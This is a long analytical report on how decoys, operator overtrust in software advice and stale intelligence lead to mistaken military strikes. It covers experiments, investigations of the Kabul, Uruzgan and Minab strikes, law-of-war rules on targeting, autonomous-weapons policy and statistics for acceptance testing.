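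The manager at TAF Industries said Ukrainian crews compare a scene with how it looked on earlier flights. This can reveal a vehicle that has appeared without the activity that usually goes with one, or a gun that has stood untouched for days. The comparison is less useful if the other side swaps a real vehicle for a copy between flights, as the Yugoslav official described. The crew would then see what looks like the same vehicle in the same place, which might make them more confident that it is real.

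Crews also look for fresh tracks. Haun relied on tracks in May 1999, when he noticed a long metal barn near the village of Viti in Kosovo. The evidence that it contained tanks was good:

- A Predator surveillance drone had recently filmed Serbian vehicles going into a similar building elsewhere.
- Intelligence reports had placed tanks in that village.
- Muddy tracks from heavy vehicles led to the barn from freshly dug earth banks of the kind the Serbs used to protect tanks.

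Haun bombed the barn, and two Turkish F-16s followed. The barn gave off pale yellowish-green smoke. Pilots from his squadron had attacked the other building the day before and seen the same smoke, along with explosions that suggested ammunition inside. Haun believed for more than ten years that he had destroyed tanks.

In 2010, he went back and met the owners. They confirmed that the tracks and earth banks were military and that the Serbs had kept tanks in the barn, though nobody could explain the smoke. But the troops had left the day before the strike, and the family had moved a tractor, a car and 60 sheep into it. The couple who owned the farm were in the adjoining house when the first bomb hit, and they escaped into the woods.

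Every clue Haun relied on was true, and no one had tried to deceive him, but the clues showed where tanks had been, not where they were. A program that detected the tracks perfectly would have had the same problem. Haun concluded that indirect signs can't replace seeing the target, and that intelligence more than six hours old was unlikely to lead to a successful strike.

Another of his strikes supports the first conclusion. On 8 April, a Predator spotted a small armoured column, and Haun saw the vehicles himself before firing a missile at a self-propelled gun. One of the villagers he met in 2010 said he had watched the attack and gave much the same account. The villager's brother said that other damaged vehicles had been towed away, either by the Serbs or by NATO's peacekeepers after the war. Haun visited only six of his strike sites, mostly near major roads because of unexploded bombs elsewhere,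 and he calls his evidence anecdotal and biased.

#### Making the other side react

A crew can also provoke a response. The founder of Fog Defence, who wrote the War on the Rocks essay, recalls a night in January 2025 when no one at his command post near Pokrovsk knew who held a trench at Kotlyne. He radioed for help as if from the trench, expecting the Russians to be listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person, and the three began to check the trench. He concluded that Russian soldiers held the position and had a prisoner.

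Before the call, the drone's camera showed nobody in the trench. The call prompted behaviour that would have been hard to explain if Ukrainians still held the trench. It is less certain that the third person was a prisoner, since the camera showed only that this person seemed to have no weapon.

#### What software is said to add

According to a manager at TAF Industries, software mainly helps crews search by reducing the amount of video they have to examine closely. It will probably also highlight a good inflatable tank, and the crew and analysts then have to work out whether the tank is real. This division of labour is plausible, but the manager works for a company that makes drones, and he gave no figures for how many decoys crews recognise with or without the software.

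The founder of Fog Defence argues that armies should now design deception for the whole automated chain of sensors, classifiers and decisions as well as for the enemy commander. He observed a human reaction to his fake call, but he writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He adds that not every targeting process is automated. This admission is more credible because it goes against his interest as a seller of decoys. He also knows of no documented use of disposable radio decoys as cheap as small attack drones, although his argument for large-scale deception on the ground depends partly on such devices.

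### Missing and one-sided evidence

Armies choose which strike videos to release, so the share of decoys in those videos can differ from the share among all targets hit. Suppose one army attacks 60 real vehicles and 40 decoys. It recognises 30 of the decoys afterwards, perhaps because they collapsed or burned too quickly, and releases videos of the other 70 strikes. An expert who spotted every remaining decoy would find 10 in 70 videos, or 14%, although 40% of the targets were decoys. If the other side published only pictures of its bombed decoys, the share would be 100%.

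An army that fools its opponent with a wooden gun may not publicise the success, because it may want to use another one and benefits if the opponent claims to have destroyed a real gun. The most successful decoys may therefore appear in the opponent's statistics as destroyed equipment.

Claims about whole operations are even harder to assess. In September 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove and the heights around it in an operation called Vivaldi. Its commander, Andriy Biletsky, said deception was a key factor in the success, and the corps described a special unit that created false signatures and a false picture of the battlefield. But Ukrainian forces also struck Russian electronic-warfare systems, attacked drone pilots, kept their plans strictly secret and, by their own count, disrupted or suppressed around 20,000 drones. Even if the corps' account is accurate,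 nobody can tell from it how much the false signatures contributed.

There seems to be no reliable public count yet of the decoys that either side hit in the 2026 fighting over Iran, and no survey of strike sites like the one in Kosovo.

Even a confirmed strike on a decoy rarely shows whether a person or the software made the mistake. The operator may have picked the object from live video or accepted a label the software suggested. The software may also have given the object a low score, and the operator may have attacked anyway because the drone was about to run out of power. A video of the impact would look the same in each case. To find out whether a classifier was deceived, an investigator would need the drone's record of the label and score it gave the object, along with the time a person selected it. Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have published such records for strikes on decoys.

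## How people act on machine verdicts: operator experiments and strike investigations

A drone's record of labels and scores would show what the software reported, but a strike also depends on how people respond. An operator may accept a wrong label, reject a correct one or never look at the label at all. The effect depends on whether the weapon attacks when the operator does nothing.

### Three forms of control

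Armed forces can divide the decision between person and machine in three ways.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Where someone can still catch a false target |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides, with advice from software | No attack | Before approval, if the person checks the object independently |
| The person may veto | Attack | Between the warning and the deadline |
| The weapon acts alone | Attack | Before launch, by limiting the area, the time and the classes of target |

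Suppose software labels 100 decoys as real targets. The operator has time to examine 50 of them and recognises 40 of those as decoys. If every attack needs approval, and the operator approves only objects they have examined, the weapons hit 10 decoys. If the operator has only a veto, the weapons hit 60, because they also hit the 50 decoys that nobody examined. Requiring approval lets real targets escape when nobody has time to examine them. And if the operator approves the unexamined objects anyway, the weapons hit the same 60 decoys.

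None of the three arrangements does much about targets the machine misses, and an operator who looks only at highlighted objects never sees them. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong output, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

Small differences in how a machine words its reports may also affect trust. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants identified simulated targets together with a software agent. In one condition, the agent reported what it "thinks" a target should be labelled, and in another it reported that it had "marked" the target. It gave no reasons in either condition. Participants distrusted the agent most in the "thinks" condition. The researchers suggest that "thinks" may have led people to ask why, whereas they may have accepted a mark without question.

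### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people defer to worthless advice from a machine. Each participant played 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission. Each round showed eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

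| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot disagreed in half the rounds, and people almost never changed their answer when it agreed. Across all rounds, the random advice therefore lowered accuracy by an average of about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

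The robot's agreement, though random, also raised confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale among participants who kept their answer. A commander who hears that the software's verdict is "hostile" and that the operator is confident may treat these as two separate pieces of evidence, but the operator's confidence comes partly from the software.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. People still reversed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements when a machine that didn't look or talk like a person gave its verdicts in a text box, which is closer to what a drone operator would see.

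The experiment is a poor model of target recognition, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. It tested memory for a symbol, and participants could not check their memory against the picture on the screen, whereas a drone operator can usually look again. The participants were students and members of the public, and they got no feedback on their answers during the task.

Following the robot may have been reasonable given how little the participants knew. A person who is right 72% of the time, and believes the robot is right 80% of the time with errors unrelated to their own, should expect their own answer to be correct in only 39% of disagreements, so switching makes sense. The online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9. Their mistake was to rate it so highly without evidence. Giving operators the system's error rate in conditions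 like those they face may therefore help more than telling them to be sceptical.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overtrust in advice about healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Asking drone operators to record their judgement first is therefore unlikely to prevent overtrust on its own.

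### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed partly hidden aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

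People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. People who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right.

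Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Most could hardly do the task, so the experiment shows how novices use an adviser. Skilled observers may behave differently.

Advice helped some participants. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people with low practice scores who changed a wrong answer to a right one after good advice, or a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice. Among those with the least background in AI, about half of these changes were improvements, which is roughly what would happen if people always followed the advice and half of it was wrong. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% were improvements.

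The advice was right only half the time, so the experiment can't show how much people would gain from a good system. Evidence from military use is mainly about speed and staffing. In the study described next, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research on the US 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. This comparison doesn't show how many of the identifications were correct.

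#### Cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. The first three results for advice below come from the easier rounds, in which every feature needed for a correct answer was at least partly visible.

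| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They were also much better at the task, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Military training may explain the difference, though the researchers say they can't prove this. The cadets were student volunteers, not experienced operators. They received a small course bonus and took the survey three years after the public did.

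The last row's count of rejected good advice appears to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about four rounds in nine came with AI advice. That makes about 524 rounds with advice, close to the 516 on which the percentages are based. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds, about 199 of their 229 "rejections" would be of this kind. The other 30 would be about half of the cases in which good advice contradicted a wrong answer. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

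Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public made almost no distinction. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An operator who did the same could be misled by a system that had passed extensive tests without decoys.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator whose system is right 99 times in 100 gets little practice in noticing its mistakes.

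Asking people how they use advice may not reveal how much it influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military moral dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. Their answers describe how they explained their decisions, but can't show what they would have decided without the advice.

### When crews trusted radar, and when they didn't

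During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The cases show what can happen when a crew has very little time to question an automated classification. Because the sensor was radar, they are not evidence of how well software recognises objects in video.

The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery also sent an electronic query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and it received no answer. Because missiles don't reply, the silence seemed to confirm the mistaken classification. But an aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either, and the British inquiry thought the Tornado's equipment had probably failed.

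Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures. It began with an error in an automated aid and continued because defaulting to the automated settings was established practice. This practice is dangerous when real threats are rare. If 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every incoming missile, mistaking just one of the 1,000 for a missile makes half of the warnings false.

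Distrusting a correct system can be just as deadly. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A general rule to trust the machine less, which might have saved the Tornado's crew, would not have prevented the shootdown.

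### Kabul and Uruzgan: people reading video

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone strike on a white Toyota Corolla killed ten civilians, three men and seven children. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that one of the men, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American humanitarian organisation. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that a strike cell in Qatar had taken him for a threat and followed his car around the city. The Intercept (2021) reported that the surveillance lasted eight hours.

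The video showed a man making several stops, giving people lifts and loading containers into his car. American officials suspected that one of the addresses was an Islamic State safe house and that the containers held explosives. That September, The New York Times reported, based partly on security-camera footage, that Ahmadi had spent an ordinary working day driving colleagues around and had filled the containers with water to take home. The military had also received intelligence that attackers would use a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul.

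The strike cell could have labelled every visible action correctly and still misjudged their purpose. Suppose attackers are using one of a city's 1,000 white Corollas, so the chance that any particular one is theirs is 0.1%. If their car is 100 times as likely as the others to stop at a suspected address, a stop there raises the chance to about 9%. Giving someone a lift is about as consistent with ordinary work as with an attack, so seeing it barely changes the chance. Over eight hours, though, many such observations can feel like mounting evidence.

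Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike, and his team interviewed 29 people. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said found no criminal negligence by any individual and called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

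The review also found a simpler error. Nobody noticed a child who was visible in the video of the compound two minutes before the launch, according to CBS News. A second viewer might have seen the child, and so might software that detects people, though there seems to be no published test of any such program on this footage. Detecting the child would not have corrected the belief that Ahmadi was an attacker, but it could have stopped the launch.

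Said told reporters that he had weeks to study the same data the strike team had for only hours, according to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. He also knew the outcome of the strike. The full report is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much the team relied on the video rather than other intelligence.

Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from the Kabul strike, which he called "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objected that his account raised questions about the methods behind the whole programme. Said's caution is justified about error rates, but innocent people elsewhere also move in ways that fit a suspected threat.

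In Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010, a Predator crew based in Nevada watched three vehicles for hours before US helicopters attacked them and killed as many as 23 civilians. Analysts in Florida watching the same video had reported children among the passengers, but the crew played this down. The military's inquiry found the crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional, and also blamed command posts that failed to pass on evidence that the vehicles were not a threat.

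People, not classifiers, made these readings, so neither strike counts as a failure of recognition software. The cases show how hard the task is even with hours of video and several viewers. They also show that a developer who uses military judgements as training labels might get wrong labels. For example, a set of clips that strike teams had judged to show attack preparations would have included Ahmadi loading water.

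### Minab: an old label in a fast system

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. This was the deadliest recent error linked to AI, although as far as is publicly known it did not involve a video classifier. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the strike and relies on officials who spoke anonymously.

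The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

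Staff at US Central Command put the site into Maven with other possible targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day of the war. Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes. The officials said some staff had relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

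On this account, the inquiry criticised how people relied on the software, along with hurried planning and gaps in the intelligence. It did not report that software had misidentified the school as a barracks. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* likewise points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning to mean that the information had been checked. The aircraft experiments measured only errors of commission.

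Unlike a decoy, the school looked like what it was, so anyone who compared its database entry with a recent image had a chance to catch the mistake. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, and it is unclear whether a review would have exposed the error.

Preparing target lists faster doesn't make checking each target faster. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If checking a target takes half an hour, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours, or 50 hours each for ten people.

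Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies, but nobody can judge how well it works without knowing how many it missed.

These findings could still change. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, and a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. A UN fact-finding mission has separately concluded that the United States failed in its legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

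Public evidence about Israel's Lavender system, which searches databases of suspected combatants in Gaza, is also disputed. Early reports said operators had only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, commanders decided how many errors to tolerate, and better software alone would not have changed that decision.

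### One model in many weapons

The strike cell in Qatar misjudged one car. If many weapons run the same model, they can all make the same mistake whenever they encounter the same kind of object, which engineers call a common-mode error.

Suppose 100 drones each encounter a decoy of the same design, and each has a 10% chance of attacking it. If their errors are independent, about ten drones will attack, and the chance that 50 or more do is practically zero. If all 100 run the same model and see the decoys from similar angles, nearly all of them may respond the same way. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them attack and a 90% chance that none do. The average loss is ten drones in both cases, so measuring only the average would miss the risk of losing all 100 at once.

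Sharing a model also weakens cross-checks. If the software at a command post uses the same model as the drone, its agreement about the same picture adds no evidence. Two different models can also share errors if developers trained them on the same mislabelled images. Data can cause the same problem without a shared model, as at Minab, where the later stages of planning started from an uncorrected database entry. But once somebody finds an error in a shared model or database, a single correction can reach every user.

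### Strikes as training labels

An army may want to retrain its software on the results of its strikes. Suppose drones attack 100 objects that the software labelled "real target", of which 60 are real and 40 are decoys. Video of the impacts exposes ten of the decoys, perhaps because they collapse, and the army records the other 90 objects as real targets destroyed.

| | Truth | The army's records |
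|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 60 | 90 |
| Decoys | 40 | 10 |
| Precision | 60% | 90% |

If developers train a system on these records, a third of the new "real" examples will be undetected decoys. More decoys may then pass as real targets in the next round of strikes and be recorded as successes. If the new version were tested on the same records, its score would rise even as it got worse at telling decoys from targets.

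An explosion can lead to this kind of wrong label. On the day of the Kabul strike, Central Command said that large secondary explosions indicated that the car had carried explosives. Nineteen days later, it admitted that the strike was a mistake and had killed civilians. By then, journalists had visited the site and spoken to the family. If the strike had been on a remote road, a record of "car bomb destroyed" might have stayed in the database permanently.

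The public does not know how often armed forces train software on unchecked strike results. An army that does this can estimate the error in its records by inspecting a random sample of the sites. If it visited 20 of the 100 sites in the example and found eight decoys, it could conclude that roughly 20% to 60% of all the objects were decoys. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the recorded 10% was too low. The sample has to be random because sites that are easy to reach may differ from the rest. If nobody can visit a site, developers can label its result "unknown" and leave it out of the training data.

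## What must be shown before an attack: law and acceptance testing

The law of war sets no minimum accuracy for recognition software. It regulates how people use weapons, so the legality of an attack depends on what the attackers knew beforehand and what else they could reasonably have found out. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

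### The rules on choosing a target

Article 48 requires armed forces to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A working enemy tank nearly always meets both conditions.

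Under Article 57, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. They must take feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Several states have declared that they take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances. A second look at a parked car is feasible if a drone can safely circle for ten more minutes, but a second look at a car speeding towards a checkpoint may not be.

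The treaty has different rules for doubt about people and doubt about objects. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. The presumption in Article 52 covers only objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. It therefore applies when there is doubt whether a family car is carrying a bomb, but not when there is doubt whether a tank is steel or plywood. Neither article gives a probability at which doubt begins.

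Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat* or who "should be recognized" as such in the circumstances. Nathan Wood explains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that this requires more of a soldier clearing a trench, who can see and hear the wounded, than of a pilot passing overhead. He and Umbrello had earlier argued that soldiers with no means of harming a tank force might count as *hors de combat*. In an endnote to the newer article, Wood calls a similar view "arguably incorrect" because nobody is truly defenceless unless captured or incapacitated.

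Article 37 distinguishes perfidy from lawful ruses and lists decoys and camouflage among the ruses. Perfidy means falsely leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intent to betray that belief. The treaty forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Mannequins with mock machine guns are lawful because they imitate soldiers, whom the enemy may attack. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots the troops who approach commits perfidy.

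It is less clear how Article 37 applies to deceiving software. A printed pattern might cause a classifier to label a missile launcher an ambulance, a mistake no person would make. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the pattern invites an adversary's confidence.

#### States outside the treaty

According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. The treaty therefore didn't bind either side in the war in which US missiles hit the school at Minab. But many of its rules, including the duty to verify targets, are also customary law, which applies to all states.

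The United States long rejected the presumption of civilian status as a rule of customary law, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to state that no such legal presumption existed. Under a July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revision is closer to the treaty but still does not specify how strong that information must be.

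#### What a classifier can contribute

| Rule | What a classifier can contribute | What attackers must learn elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military objective (Article 52) | The type of object, such as a tank or truck | How the enemy uses it and what destroying it would achieve |
| Distinction between people (Articles 48 and 51) | Visible uniforms, weapons and firing | Who an armed person is, or why somebody is digging |
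| Doubt (Articles 50 and 52) | A calibrated score for each label | The base rate, and how much doubt is acceptable |
| Verification (Article 57) | One check, and sometimes a warning that people are in view | How old the intelligence is and which other checks are feasible |
| *Hors de combat* (Article 41) | Raised hands, a dropped rifle or a motionless body | Whether the motionless person is unconscious |
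| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | A count of visible people | Who is indoors and how large the military advantage is |

The outputs in the middle column are most useful as reasons not to attack. A detector's report of a child in a courtyard is reason enough to pause, even if the detector is often wrong. A label of "tank" or "armed man" is only part of the case for attacking.

### A plywood tank and a bus

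Suppose a classifier labels both a plywood tank and a crowded bus "tank", and a commander attacks both. The classifier has made the same kind of error twice. The attack on the plywood tank wastes a missile, but no rule protects the decoy, which is arguably a military objective itself because it helps the enemy by drawing fire.

In the second case, civilians die. That isn't automatically a violation, because courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. Wood traces this principle to the Hostages Case, a trial of German generals after the Second World War. Test results are part of that information, so they can affect whether an attack was lawful. If the army knew from tests that its software confuses buses with tanks, and still used it on a bus route without another check, the commander could hardly call the mistake reasonable.

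Mistaking a decoy for a real target can also have grave results if civilians are nearby. An attacker might accept a risk to a family living next to what appears to be a missile launcher because destroying it would save many lives. If the launcher is a plywood decoy, the family may die for no military gain. The attack could still have been lawful on the information available, but only if the attacker made the feasible checks.

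### What "hostile intent" means

In the US military's standing rules of engagement, "hostile intent" is the threat of imminent use of force against US forces or the people and property they are protecting. It also covers a threat of force to impede their mission. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. A "hostile act" is an attack or other use of force that has already begun. Either one allows soldiers to defend themselves, whoever the other person is.

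The definition concerns a threat, which soldiers judge from a person's conduct, means and surroundings. Someone may privately want to attack but pose no imminent threat. Someone else may point a rifle at soldiers because he mistakes them for robbers and thinks he is defending his home, and the soldiers may still reasonably see a threat.

Once commanders have declared an enemy force hostile, soldiers may attack its members for belonging to it, unless those members are *hors de combat* or otherwise protected. A program that predicts intent would therefore add little to the decision about an enemy soldier in uniform. It would matter much more for an unknown driver approaching a checkpoint, whose intentions are far harder to infer.

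Software could help by reporting that a person has raised a weapon or a car has ignored a signal. The label "hostile" is less useful because it could mean membership of an enemy force, threatening behaviour or a guess about someone's plans. Each meaning would require different evidence and could justify a different response.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that such weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones (quoted in Wood). Critics say these difficulties arise because machines lack human judgement, and add that some weapons are too unpredictable to use lawfully.

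The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) shares the concern about predictability, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, which makes it hard to judge beforehand which civilians will be at risk.

Wood replies that the principle of distinction regulates attacks, not weapons. A bomb can't distinguish civilians from combatants, so the person who drops it has to. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks may be lawful to use in an empty desert but unlawful to use near a building site.

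Wood thinks that in wars where fighters don't wear uniforms, a cautious program would treat each person as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that the person was taking part in the fighting. Aiming a weapon at troops might provide that evidence. He acknowledges that lookouts, people laying bombs and people directing mortar fire by phone would be hard to detect.

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the soldiers inside. A bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and an expected three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. He argues that if the expected civilian deaths are low enough to permit the bomb, the drone is permitted too. Since attackers must minimise civilian harm, the commander would have to choose the drone.

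The main question is what counts as the target. Wood says it is the command centre, so the death of the cleaner with the mop is incidental, as it would be if a bomb hit the building. He adds that a machine can't carry out an attack in the legal sense because it isn't an agent. A critic can answer that the drone singles out the cleaner and shoots her, so the duty to verify and the presumption of civilian status should apply to her individually.

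Wood is right that the drone gives the cleaner a better chance of surviving, at least with his invented numbers. His argument is weaker for a weapon that searches a whole district for armed people. Such a weapon has no command centre as its target, so the case for using it depends on how accurately it labels each person. Wood accepts that weapons without limits on time and area could pose grave risks.

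His defence also holds only if the weapon is reliable and its user understands its limitations. He gives no error rates, and he sometimes seems too confident, given the thin evidence on recognising surrender. He also describes military vehicles as "often unmistakable", an impression that decoy makers exploit. Resolving the dispute in a particular case therefore depends partly on test results.

### US policy and the UN talks

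The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

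The Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy* reports that the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons named decoys among the possible causes of failure. The directive used "unintended engagement" to mean force that damages people or objects the operators didn't intend to target. An autonomous weapon that destroys a plywood tank can therefore fail by the Pentagon's standards even if nobody has broken the law.

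Both versions of the directive call for tests against adaptive adversaries. But the directive doesn't contain specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is also unclear how much recognition software the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

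In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The latest public version is from 2023.

The memorandum also orders officials to draw up standard testing methods. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. A system that rejects every known decoy but mistakes a decoy of a new design for a real target may be reliable but not robust by these definitions.

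An April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told reporters that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current systems.

The Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according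 to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

International talks have not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

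Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays a Washington Post report on an earlier dispute over the draft text. In September, US and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", along with a provision for a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. If the final text also leaves out reliability, armies will still need reliable weapons to comply with existing duties on distinction and precautions.

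### How many clean trials are enough?

A system that mistakes one decoy in 1,000 for a real target has a 74% chance of making no such mistake in a test of 300 decoys. An error-free test of that size therefore doesn't prove that the system's error rate is zero.

If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

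(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true error rate were above the bound, an error-free test would occur less than one time in 20.

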